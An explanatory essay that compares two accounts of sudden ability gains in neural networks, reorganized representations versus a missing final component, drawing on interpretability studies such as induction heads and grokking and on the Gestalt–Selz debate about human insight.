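# Restructuring or Completion: How to Tell Whether a Network Reorganized Its Representations or Gained a Missing Part

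## Two explanations of a sudden gain in ability

A jump is a rapid rise in a neural network's performance on a task over a short stretch of training, model size or context length (the amount of text the network receives at once). For example, a network's score may stay near the level of guessing for thousands of training steps and then climb close to perfection within a few hundred. A jump can happen because the network reorganized how it represents its inputs, or because it gained the last part of a set that was otherwise already in place. Gestalt psychologists made a similar distinction when they described insight as restructuring.

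Two hypothetical networks learn to identify the larger of two numbers. On pairs they weren't trained on, both score 50 percent for 10,000 steps, then climb to 100 percent over the next 300. Their accuracy curves are identical.

Early in training, the disconnected network already had nearly everything it needed to compare numbers. One part encoded numbers by size, and the network used it to continue counting sequences. Another part compared two quantities, and the network used it to tell which of two words was longer. No connection carried the numbers to the comparing part until training built one.

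The recoded network first encoded each number as an arbitrary label that carried no information about size, and it answered the training pairs by memorizing which number in each pair was correct. Later in training, it replaced these labels with a code that places the numbers in order along a line, and it now uses their positions to find the answer.

### Parts of a network and tools for testing them

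A network processes an input by computing a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer. The pattern of activations that an input produces is the network's representation of that input. A list of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, so researchers can describe representations by their distances, angles and dimensions, and this description is called the feature geometry.

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "this number is large" or "this text is in French", usually as a direction in the activity space. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal computations of networks, write the representation *h* of an input *x* as an approximate sum of such directions:

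h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is the direction of one feature, and each α is the strength of that feature in the input. The formula is an approximation that holds only in some settings, because networks also encode some properties along curves or across several interacting subspaces. The survey also requires that raising or lowering a feature change the network's behavior in the corresponding way.

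Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and update a representation of each token from layer to layer. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation. The readout is the part that turns existing features into an output.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues, made the induction head widely known. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed, so after the sequence A B C A B it predicts C. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that passes information about each token to the next position, and the two heads form a circuit.

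Researchers track a network's development using checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on a narrower set of examples.

Researchers in this field often use two interventions, ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes or neutralizes a component to see what stops working. Activation patching copies internal activity from one run or model into another to test what that activity causes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a common form, in which the researcher overwrites some activations with ones saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again and inserts the Eiffel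 Tower activation at one layer and one position. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the answer in the new context. If nothing changes, the relevant information lies elsewhere.

### Working definitions of completion and restructuring

In completion, a network gains a new part while its existing parts keep their features and their roles (the jobs they do within a circuit), so deleting the new part restores the earlier system. In restructuring, existing parts take on different features or roles, so deleting what is new does not restore the earlier system.

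Deleting what is new destroys the ability in both imagined networks, but they differ in what they can still do afterwards. Cutting the new connection in the disconnected network returns it to its state at step 10,000, when it guessed on pairs of numbers but could continue counting sequences and pick the longer word. Erasing the ordered line from the recoded network makes it fail on unseen pairs and also on the training pairs it used to answer from memory, because the labels that memory depended on no longer exist.

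The definitions also predict what happens when a researcher adds the new part to an old checkpoint. Adding the connection to the disconnected network at step 10,000 should produce the ability at once. Adding the stage that reads off positions to the recoded network's old checkpoint should have no effect, because that stage would receive arbitrary labels.

Barez and colleagues note that in real networks, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the behavior it is supposed to produce, and that redundant pathways often contribute to that behavior. "Brings back the earlier system" therefore has to mean a close match rather than an exact one.

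Under these definitions, a change can count as completion even if it introduces a new code. If the recoded network had built its ordered line beside the labels and left the labels and the remembered pairs working, deleting the line would restore the earlier system, so the change would be completion. The classification also depends on which checkpoints a researcher compares. A network might spend 9,000 steps replacing its code and only the last 300 building the connection that lets it use the code. Comparing the start and end of the run would then show restructuring, but comparing checkpoints just before and after the jump in ability would show completion.

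### Why an abrupt curve does not discriminate

Many descriptions of sudden gains treat the shape of the performance curve as evidence about the process that produced it. Grokking, first reported by Power, Burda and colleagues in *Grokking* (2022), is a jump in performance on unseen examples long after the network has memorized the training examples. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) says that grokking networks stay on a long plateau "before abruptly reorganizing internally". Yet the same discussion reports that circuits form gradually while accuracy stays flat, which suggests that a slow process produces the sudden jump.

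Part of the abruptness can come from how the model is scored. Accuracy gives credit only when the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability than every alternative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a model whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test item. Its accuracy can remain zero if one wrong answer always stays slightly more probable. If a hidden quantity *s* grows smoothly and the benchmark score is 1 when *s* ≥ τ and 0 otherwise, the score jumps from 0 to 1 at τ.

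Either imagined network could produce its accuracy curve through steady change. The new connection might strengthen by the same small amount at every step, or the numbers might move into order at a constant pace. The network starts answering a pair correctly when the growing signal outweighs its earlier, arbitrary preference for the wrong number. If those preferences are about equally strong across pairs, the wrong answers become correct at about the same time and accuracy jumps.

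Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, measured the gap between the two kinds of score in transformers of six sizes on eight algorithmic tasks. The log-probability of the right answer passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50 percent. Billa still dates the ability by accuracy, because accuracy at that earlier point was typically between 0 and 15 percent, too low to say that the model could do the task.

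Scoring thresholds do not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability of the correct choice and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Performance still began to improve only once the model's overall prediction error in pretraining had fallen below a certain level. This is good evidence that some jumps are real changes in output, but it does not show what changed inside the model, because even a smooth score measures behavior.

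Measurements inside a network show that gradual change can underlie a real jump in ability. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to read sixteen numbers and output the sums of neighboring pairs, with totals wrapping around at 17. The loss, a continuous measure of error, barely moved between steps 50 and 150 and then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the share of attention on the correct positions was already rising from near 0 toward near 0.8. The network could also copy the first number, the easiest part of the task, well before it could add.

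This partly resembles the disconnected network, because the slow component was the routing of information. But the representations also changed. During the plateau, those at different output positions became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction), and they spread apart again as performance improved. A new route changes what later layers receive, so a change in their activity doesn't by itself show that the network restructured its representations.

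A network's representations can also improve gradually even when its accuracy jumps suddenly. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) divided networks into an encoder, which produces the final representation, and a linear readout. They tracked how easily flat boundaries could separate the representations of different answers. In grokking on modular addition, permutations and parity problems, separability improved throughout training. Roughly 5 to 50 percent of the total improvement in separability on test examples came before test accuracy began to jump. The representations were therefore already changing before the jump, but the measure is coarse and does not identify which features changed, so it cannot classify these cases as restructuring.

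The opposite mismatch also occurs, when a fast internal change comes before the change in behavior. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles and then asked for small blue ones. At one point in training, the course of learning turned suddenly. After that, direct interventions on the model's internal activity could produce the unseen combination, while ordinary prompts still failed. A curve based on prompts alone would have dated the ability too late.

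A whole circuit can change abruptly even if none of its components does. Barez and colleagues report controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behavior. The heads' contributions were largely additive, and the sharp transition came from their sum.

### Three separate questions

Accounts of sudden gains in ability often conflate three questions that each need their own evidence: whether the network's behavior changed abruptly, whether its internal representations changed, and whether the change in representations caused the gain.

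The accuracy curve of a sudden gain can fit both explanations, as a training history in Lam-Muir's *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) shows. A small network learned to follow chains of relations expressed in English-like sentences. It took 13,055 epochs (units of training) to master chains of three relations, then 8 more to master chains of four. During the first stretch, its accuracy on four-relation chains never exceeded 3 out of 40. The network may have built the machinery in that stretch and then gained a last part, but Lam-Muir declines to conclude either that it reused earlier machinery or that the longer skill was already present and hidden.

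A model's behavior can improve while a relevant internal representation stays the same. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a language model with about a billion parameters through 13 checkpoints of training that rewarded correct answers to grade-school math problems. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent. They planted errors in worked solutions and trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to detect them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes for one error type scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at every checkpoint, a spread within the margin of error. A similar probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer token, but hardly at all at the intermediate reasoning steps. The accuracy gain was small and gradual, and the probes covered only one kind of representation,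 so the result doesn't show how often behavior improves in this way.

A network's hidden representation can also change while its output stays the same. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analyze a network with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, whose output for an input *x* is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, changes the hidden representation from W₁x to QW₁x but leaves the output the same, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x equals W₂W₁x. In a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, they rearranged the hidden activity for 1,024 images until it formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label on the training set. A changed representation therefore need not bring any gain in ability. When ability does improve, the gain can come entirely from later layers that use an unchanged representation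 differently.

Answering the third question requires intervening during training. Ablating an induction head in a finished model shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation caused the jump. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, as the model's use of context improves sharply. To test whether the heads cause the improvement, they altered the architecture to directly supply what a head in an earlier layer normally contributes. According to Barez and colleagues, one-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models made the jump earlier than they did without the change.

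Later experiments narrowed down which components have to form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 quantities to describe the training of a small transformer, three of which together make up an induction head. When training was restricted to those three, the dynamics were very similar and the head emerged slightly sooner. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues held chosen activations fixed throughout training and identified three interacting subcircuits behind the jump. Gopalani and Hu shortened the plateau in their addition task by multiplying attention tenfold at the correct positions, and prolonged it by scaling attention down.

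These experiments are strong evidence that particular internal changes caused particular gains, but they do not yet show whether those changes were completion or restructuring. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to supply a missing contribution, and the ability followed, as completion would predict. But the alteration also affected the models' training, so the result cannot show whether the parts present in an ordinary model before the jump kept their features and roles through it.

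## Restructuring and completion in the psychology of thinking

Since the 1920s, psychologists have argued over whether people solve difficult problems by reorganizing what they already have in mind or by finding the one missing piece. The question is similar to the one about networks, but psychologists can't delete part of a person's thoughts and check whether the earlier system comes back, as researchers can with a network.

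### Restructuring in Gestalt psychology

Gestalt psychologists, who took their name from the German word for form or shape, held that people perceive and think in organized wholes, and that the role of a part depends on the whole it belongs to. For example, when someone looks at a line drawing of a transparent cube for a few seconds, the face that seemed to be in front seems to move to the back, although no line on the page has changed.

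Three members of the school applied this idea to problem solving. Wolfgang Köhler studied chimpanzees that had to get food out of their reach, and he attributed their successes to insight into how the things around them were related. Max Wertheimer called the change in a thinker's view of a problem *Umkrempelung*, roughly "turning inside out". Karl Duncker wrote in 1926 that every problem situation contains a gap, which the thinker closes by changing the structure of the whole. As Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019) note in *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving*, Duncker later claimed that moments of sudden comprehension are always moments of sudden restructuring.

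*Changes in semantic memory structure support successful problem-solving and analogical transfer* (Bieth, Kenett and colleagues, 2024) uses a riddle that shows what the term means. A man in a bar orders a glass of water, and the bartender aims a shotgun at him. The man thanks the bartender and leaves.

Most people first assume that the man is thirsty. The water is then a drink, the shotgun is a threat, and the thanks make no sense. The solution is that the man has hiccups. He wanted the water as a remedy, and the bartender helped by using the shotgun to frighten him, which cured the hiccups. The people, objects and actions in the story are the same, but almost all of them now have a different function. These functions depend on each other, because the shotgun can replace the water only if the water was a remedy.

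### Selz's theory of completion

Otto Selz, who carried out his experiments in Bonn in 1910, explained problem solving as filling a gap. He argued against the view that each thought triggers the next through past associations. Selz (1913), in *Über die Gesetze des geordneten Denkverlaufs* (*On the Laws of Ordered Thinking*), discusses an example from the psychologist Narziß Ach. A person who sees the digits 6 and 2 thinks of 8, 4 or 3, depending on whether the task is to add, subtract or divide. According to constellation theory, the most refined version of the association view, the digits activate all three answers, the task strengthens the ideas associated with it, and the person thinks of the answer with the most combined support.

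Selz proposed instead that the task and the digits merge into one structure with an empty place, such as "6 + 2 = __". A person who has learned the whole fact can retrieve it from this outline. Selz called the whole fact a complex, the outline a schema, and the process *Komplexergänzung*, or complex completion. A fragment of a complex can also bring back the rest, as when the first words of a poem bring back the next line. But a schema guides the search more precisely, because it specifies how the missing piece relates to the given ones.

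*A neglected pioneer of psychology* (Proctor and Ridderinkhof, 2022) describes how Selz extended the theory from recall to new ideas in a second volume, published in 1922. He asked people questions such as why candles give light, then had them report how they had reached their answers. He argued that people without a ready answer combine or extend methods from problems they have solved before, guided by a schema of the goal. Selz also applied the theory during the First World War, when he studied accident records and found that aircraft crews had never formed schemas for emergencies, so he recommended that they practice handling them.

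In Selz's terms, someone solving the bar riddle needs a schema with a gap, such as "a complaint that both a glass of water and a fright can relieve". Completion happens when memory fills the gap with "hiccups". But a person who still sees the water as a drink and the gun as a threat would not form that schema, so the water and the gun must change functions first. A defender of Selz could answer that people build the schema from general questions they have used before, such as "What could these two things have in common?" The two theories therefore differ much more over how a thinker arrives at the right gap than over how the thinker fills it.

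### The dispute of 1923 to 1927

Wilhelm Benary, who worked under Köhler in Berlin, reviewed Selz's second volume in 1923 in *Psychologische Forschung*, the journal of the Gestalt school. He called it a "machine theory" that was essentially the same as association theory. In his reading, Selz described an organism that was set up in advance to run in a single direction and could never produce a truly new thought. He also objected that Selz had claimed Köhler's experiments with apes as support. Selz and Köhler both said that the apes showed insight, but Selz traced their behavior to memory, so Benary thought the agreement was only apparent.

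The quarrel became bitter after Kurt Koffka, another leading Gestalt psychologist, published a handbook chapter on the "new psychology" in 1925. Koffka granted that Selz had tried to break with constellation theory, but he argued that Selz's method could never refute it, because the experiments relied on what people said afterwards about their thinking. A defender of associations could always explain such reports by adding another assumption. Koffka credited Kurt Lewin, a member of his own school, with the refutation. Lewin had found many conditions in which associations had no visible effect on how people carried out a task, even after hundreds of repetitions.

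Selz and his colleague Karl Bühler both replied in 1926. Selz said he had coined the term "constellation theory" in 1913 and that Koffka's criticism of the theory closely followed his own. He rejected the label "machine theory" and matched Koffka's concepts to his own one by one. For example, he equated what Köhler called insight with a newly acquired awareness of how things are related. Bühler wrote that the two theories did not differ "by a hair's breadth" on the orderly course of thought.

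Koffka answered in 1927 that his theory differed too much in kind from Selz's to have been borrowed from it. He added that Selz's laboratory tasks had little to do with real productive thinking. Because they were arguing over credit, Selz had a reason to make the theories look alike and Koffka the opposite, so neither man is a reliable guide to how far the theories differed.

Proctor and Ridderinkhof agree partly with Selz and partly with Koffka. They agree with Selz that he was the first to criticize Ach's theory as a constellation theory, and they think that Benary and Koffka overlooked how much the schema changed. But they also agree with Koffka that reports given after the fact could not settle the matter. They endorse Jean and George Mandler's conclusion, in a 1964 book on the history of the psychology of thinking, that the main difference was Koffka's emphasis on the emergence of new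 qualities, which had little place in Selz's theory. The Mandlers added that later researchers had tended to prefer Selz's "machine" position, and that both sides had helped replace constellation theory with a psychology of structured thought.

A quality is new in this sense if it belongs to the whole and to none of the parts alone. A shotgun isn't a remedy by itself, so a Gestalt psychologist could say that its function as a remedy emerges in the new reading of the riddle. Selz could answer that the solver already knew that a fright cures hiccups and has now retrieved that fact. We cannot use the riddle to decide between these descriptions. On either one, though, the shotgun and the water changed roles, which answers the narrower question of whether the old parts kept theirs.

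The Nazi government dismissed Selz, who was Jewish, from his post in 1933, and he died in or near Auschwitz in 1943. His ideas reached later psychologists mainly through his Dutch student Adriaan de Groot, who studied how people think about chess. Herbert Simon, who with Allen Newell developed the theory of problem solving as information processing, credited Selz with a fundamental insight into the kind of memory a thinking system needs.

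### Representational change and ordinary thinking

Stellan Ohlsson later restated restructuring in terms of information processing. He asked why people get stuck on insight problems that they eventually solve without help, since they must have had the necessary knowledge all along. He proposed that past experience leads them to represent such problems in a way that excludes the solution, and that changing the representation can then activate the dormant knowledge.

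Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, tested two ways this change could happen. In constraint relaxation, the solver drops an assumption about what counts as a solution. In chunk decomposition, the solver breaks a familiar pattern into its pieces. They gave people false equations, written in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, to correct by moving one stick.

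For example, III = III + III becomes true if the solver turns the upright stick of the plus sign on its side. The plus sign becomes a second equals sign, and the equation reads III = III = III. The same stick is now part of a different symbol. To think of this move, people have to drop the assumptions from school arithmetic that they may not change the operators (the plus, minus and equals signs) and that an equation should state a calculation.

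The theory predicts that assumptions about the whole equation are harder to drop than assumptions about a single number. It also predicts that people find it harder to break up an X, whose slanted sticks mean nothing alone, than a VII, which consists of a V and two I's. Knoblich and colleagues gave 20 students two sets of six problems, with up to five minutes for each.

| False equation | Solution | What the solver must change | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
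|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Two numbers | 40 s | 33 s |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | A number and an operator | 155 s | 38 s |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | An operator and the form of the equation | 300 s (the limit) | 10 s |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | A number, by breaking up the X | 140 s | 42 s |

The equations in the table come from the first set, and the second set used new equations of the same types. The times in the first set followed the predicted order, as did those of 38 other people who solved different equations. In the second set, the differences between the types disappeared, as the theory predicts if people keep a new representation once they have found it. But the experimenters told participants the solution whenever time ran out, and the same trick worked in the second set, so some of the improvement could come from remembering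 the trick.

Constraint relaxation can be classed as completion or restructuring, depending on whether a researcher compares the solver's long-term knowledge or their current representation of the problem. The solver's knowledge of numerals and arithmetic stays the same, but a part they weren't using becomes available, which resembles completion. In the solver's representation of the equation, however, a stick changes its role, which fits restructuring.

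Robert Weisberg has long argued, including in a 1981 paper with Joseph Alba, that people solve insight problems with the same processes they use for routine ones. If he is right, dropping a false assumption should often leave people with more work to do. Bilalić and colleagues found a pattern of this kind with the equation VI = VI + VI, which only 43 percent of participants solved in five minutes. The experimenters then told the others that they could change the operators too, but only another 15 percent of all participants solved it in the next two minutes. A second hint, that they could change only the operators, added 23 percent. These results show that removing one obstacle often isn't enough, but they don't refute Ohlsson's theory, because the first hint left the assumption about the form of the equation in place.

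Ash, Cushen and Wiley (2009), in *Obstacles in Investigating the Role of Restructuring in Insightful Problem Solving*, separate three assumptions that theories of restructuring usually combine:

- **Representational difficulty:** the problem is hard because of how people first represent it.
- **Representational change:** people solve it by changing that representation.
- **Discontinuity:** the path to the solution contains a break and is not a steady accumulation of progress.

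They argue that each assumption needs its own evidence before anyone can claim that restructuring requires special mental processes. The times on the matchstick problems mainly support the assumption of representational difficulty. Someone who thinks insight is ordinary could accept the assumptions of difficulty and change and reject only discontinuity.

### Evidence that representations change

A correct answer doesn't show that a person's representation changed, and Bieth and colleagues call it circular to infer restructuring from success alone. Psychologists have therefore looked for signs of the change itself.

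One such sign is where people look. Bilalić and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 61 people working on VI = VI + VI and divided each person's solving time into ten equal intervals. At first, everyone looked mostly at the numbers, spending over three times as long on them as on the operators. People who failed kept looking mainly at the numbers, while people who succeeded looked more and more at the plus sign, which had to be changed to solve the problem.

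This fits a change of representation, but an easier equation in the same experiment shows why gaze alone is weak evidence. People only had to move a stick within one number to correct that equation, which required no restructuring, yet those who solved it also looked more and more at the crucial symbol before they answered. The stronger evidence from VI = VI + VI is that solvers shifted their attention from one kind of symbol to another that they had largely ignored.

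A different method measures how closely people connect ideas. In the first experiment by Bieth and colleagues, participants worked on riddles such as the one about the bar. Before and after a ten-minute attempt, they rated how strongly 190 pairs of words were related. The analysis covered 22 successful attempts and 120 failures. Among solvers, word pairs that mattered for the solution became more closely related, and so did pairs that had seemed remote at the start. A second experiment with 118 people confirmed the result more clearly for remote pairs than for solution-relevant pairs.

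To test whether these changes came from knowing the answer, Bieth and colleagues told the solution to 25 people who had failed and then had them rate the words again. The pairs that mattered for the solution moved together more in this group than in the 47 people who had found the answer themselves, so learning the answer can be enough to produce that change. Remote pairs changed more in the people who had solved the riddle, which makes that change a better candidate for a trace of the solving process. But this difference appeared in only one of the four measures of connection, and the solvers also knew the answer when they gave their second ratings.

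Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025), in *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, looked for restructuring in the brain. They scanned 31 people as they tried to recognize objects in Mooney images, black-and-white pictures so stark that an object at first looks like meaningless patches. After each answer, participants rated how sudden, pleasant and certain it felt, and the sum of the three ratings was the insight score.

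For each image, the researchers compared the pattern of brain activity half a second after the image appeared with the pattern when the person pressed a button to signal a solution. In two of six visual regions, the pattern changed more when a correct answer had a higher insight score. To test whether the later patterns carried information about the objects, the researchers measured how similar the brain patterns for different images were to one another, and compared these similarities with those in two artificial networks, one trained on pictures and one on text. The match with both networks increased more from the early to the late pattern when insight was stronger. Five days later, participants also had better memory for objects they had recognized with strong insight.

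The changes were small but consistent. They show that the patterns in these regions became more informative about the object, but not that the new pattern replaced the old one. If the brain kept the early pattern intact and added an unrelated pattern of equal strength, the correlation between the early and late activity would still fall from 1 to about 0.71. A drop in similarity is therefore compatible with completion as well as restructuring.

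### Whether the change is sudden

The best-known evidence for discontinuity comes from people's sense of their own progress. According to *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, Janet Metcalfe had people rate how close they felt to a solution while they worked. The ratings rose gradually on algebra problems but stayed low on insight problems until just before the answer. But the ratings don't measure the representation itself, which may change without the person noticing.

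Measurements of the representation have given mixed results. In 1994, Francis Durso and colleagues had people working on the bar riddle repeatedly rate how related certain words were. On average, people gradually rated the words key to the solution as more closely related. But the average would also change gradually if each person changed their mind abruptly at a different moment. In 2012, Patrick Cushen and Jennifer Wiley examined individuals working on a geometric puzzle and classified 68 percent of the patterns as sudden and 32 percent as gradual.

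Danek, Williams and Wiley (2018) used a larger set of problems. They showed 30 students films of 18 magic tricks, three times each, and asked them to work out how each was done. Before the first showing and after each one, the students rated how important six verbs were to the solution. In one trick, a wine glass disappears under a cloth because the magician secretly turns it over, so the key verb was "flipping". The students marked their ratings on a five-inch line, and an increase of at least two inches between two showings counted as sudden.

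Of 208 correct solutions, 14 percent followed a sudden increase in the rating of the key verb and 10 percent followed a gradual one. In the rest, the ratings stayed flat, fell or moved up and down. Sudden restructuring thus appeared in few solutions, although some students may have changed their view during the first showing, too early for the method to detect.

The eye movements that Bilalić and colleagues recorded also suggested a gradual change. Solvers began to look at the plus sign more than non-solvers did after about 60 percent of their solving time, well before they announced the answer. Members of the same team later argued in *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving* (Graf, Danek and colleagues, 2023) that common statistical methods can make a sudden change look gradual. They used change-point analysis, which estimates when a trend breaks, and found that the solvers'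 shift to the plus sign came at around 90 percent of their solving time. A standard analysis of the same data made the rise appear to begin earlier because it fits one smooth trend to the whole period.

This does not show that the gradual pattern from 2019 was an error. Graf and colleagues call their paper a re-analysis of the earlier study, but they also describe the data as a different set, which they present because its jump is sudden. In these data, 34 percent of participants solved the problem without a hint, compared with 43 percent in the earlier paper. The result shows that sudden shifts can occur and that some methods make them look gradual, but not how common sudden shifts are. Even a shift within one interval could take up to 30 seconds in a five-minute attempt, since each interval is a tenth of the attempt.

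The same data also show restructuring that was not sudden. After participants heard that they could change the operators, those who went on to solve the problem turned to the plus sign gradually, over the second half of the remaining time. They knew from the hint what kind of symbol to consider, but they still needed time to find the right one.

### Whether the feeling of insight tracks the change

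*Restructuring processes and Aha! experiences in insight problem solving* (Wiley and Danek, 2023) describes insight as a new interpretation that allows an abrupt shift. If the "aha" feeling reflects that shift, it should be strongest when the representation changes fastest. Two studies support this. In the magic-trick experiment, correct solutions felt more like an aha after a sudden change in the ratings than after a gradual one. Bilalić and colleagues found that the solution felt less sudden and surprising the earlier solvers had started looking at the crucial symbol.

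Other results weaken the connection. Cushen and Wiley found almost the same aha ratings for sudden and gradual changes, though they used only one puzzle and put more weight on surprise than the later magic-trick study did. In a 2011 experiment by Jessica Ellis and colleagues, people unscrambled letters that included one irrelevant letter. They gradually looked away from that letter several seconds before they found the word. This happened whether or not the answer seemed to pop into their heads, so a gradual change can come with a sudden feeling. Ohlsson had suggested in 1992 that insight might only seem sudden because people can't observe most of their own thinking.

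An aha feeling without restructuring is harder to demonstrate. Some students in the magic-trick study reported strong aha moments although their ratings of the key verb stayed flat, but they may have understood the trick the first time they saw it. Becker and colleagues found that 40.5 percent of wrong answers came with high insight scores, but the people who gave those answers may still have reorganized the image into something that wasn't there.

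Self-reports also suggest that restructuring isn't limited to insight. Stuyck gave 42 people 70 word puzzles and asked whether they had been stuck and whether they had restructured the problem. People could have insights without first getting stuck. Restructuring preceded insight solutions more often than other solutions, but it seemed to be a general problem-solving skill.

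## Three ways a last part can complete an ability

Completion can take three forms, depending on what the ability lacks, and each needs its own test. Suppose a network can't yet identify the larger of two numbers. The part that compares them may still make too many mistakes. Or that part may work well, but the network may multiply its output by almost zero. Or the network may encode the sizes of both numbers but have no part that turns them into an answer.

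| Form of completion | Situation before the jump | Test on a checkpoint from before the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Last factor | All the necessary parts work except one | Score each part separately, then supply the weak one |
| Opened gate | All the parts work, but the network multiplies the output of one by almost zero | Raise the multiplier and change nothing else |
| New readout | The features contain the necessary information, but no later stage uses it for the task | Lock the features and train only a readout |

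A change counts as completion only if the other parts also keep their features and roles through the jump.

### A last factor

Suppose a network succeeds at a task only when all *k* parts work. If each part works with probability *s*, independently of the others, the network succeeds with probability *s*ᵏ. With five parts, success is about 0.03 when *s* is 0.5, 0.33 when *s* is 0.8, and 0.77 when *s* is 0.95. Raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore adds about 0.30 to the probability of success, while the smaller increase from 0.8 to 0.95 adds about 0.45.

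In this example all five parts improve together, so none of them is the last. If they improve at different times, the effect of each one depends on the state of the others. Suppose one part's success rate rises from 0.1 to 0.95. If the other four each work half of the time, overall success rises from 0.006 to 0.06. If they each already work 95 percent of the time, it rises from 0.08 to 0.77. The same improvement has thirteen times the effect, so the last part to improve can seem to produce the whole ability, even though the task needs every part equally.

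A researcher can check this explanation by measuring each part's success rate separately and multiplying the rates. If the network does worse on the whole task than the product predicts, something else is missing, such as a connection between the parts. If it does better, the parts probably often fail on the same inputs. For example, if five parts all fail on the same 20 percent of inputs, the network succeeds on 80 percent of inputs, while the product predicts 33 percent.

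In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues proposed that this arithmetic partly explains sudden gains in generative models. They trained diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, on simple figures that varied in shape, color and size. The training set contained large red circles and three other kinds of figure, each differing from a large red circle in one property. A small blue triangle thus differed from every training image in at least two properties.

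Throughout training, the model generated images, and classifiers estimated the probabilities that each image had the right shape, color and size. The score was the product of the three probabilities. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the 4th epoch, but most images stayed red until the 10th. Around the 20th epoch, the model began to produce blue figures in combinations that differed from the training set by one property. It produced small blue triangles only around the 40th, when their score rose suddenly. A score that added the three probabilities instead of multiplying them rose smoothly.

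The product is the better measure here, because a red triangle doesn't satisfy a request for a small blue one. But the timing doesn't fit the assumption of independent parts. If "make it blue" were a single part, the model could have used it for small triangles as soon as it worked for other new combinations, about 20 epochs earlier. The last factor was apparently the much narrower ability to make small triangles blue. The experiment shows how a late factor can hold back a product, but it doesn't show that the network had built separate, reusable parts for shape, color and size.

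Okawa and colleagues also describe a simple mathematical model. At each step, a network has probability *p* of learning each of *n* basic abilities, and it never forgets one. The probability that it has learned all of them by step *t* is:

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.01, the probability of having a single ability passes one half at step 69, of having all five abilities at step 204, and of having all 25 at step 359. A network that needs 25 times as many abilities therefore takes only about five times as long, so many complex skills can appear within a short period. But the model assumes completion, since each basic ability stays the same once learned. It therefore shows that completion could produce a burst of new skills, but doesn't show that real networks gain skills this way.

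Another of their experiments shows why a missing part can be hard to add. They chose training images that led the model to associate one element of its instructions with small triangles, so it drew small triangles when they asked for small circles. Further training on small circles did not correct this, because the model had a faulty part as well as a missing one. The training also made the model forget some of what it had learned about color and shape.

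The arithmetic explains how gradual improvement in the parts can make the whole improve suddenly. In other cases, the network learns the last part abruptly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers), with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random values.

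In one task, the model had to continue a repeated list. After a list that ran from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, the right answer was 9. The probability of the right answer stayed very small and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, so a scoring threshold cannot explain the jump. The timing of the jump varied from run to run. All the runs at the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did.

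To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after the jump, using attention maps, which describe how much each attention head draws from each token. They made one head at a time in the earlier checkpoint use the map from the later one, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Transferring the maps of the top 16 heads together closed most of the gap between the checkpoints. One of these heads attended to the previous token and another copied earlier tokens, much like the two heads of the induction circuit.

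The earlier checkpoint still used its own weights to compute what the heads carried and what later layers did with it, so it could already do the rest of the task once its heads attended to the right positions. This real network closely resembles the imagined disconnected one, which lacked only the connection.

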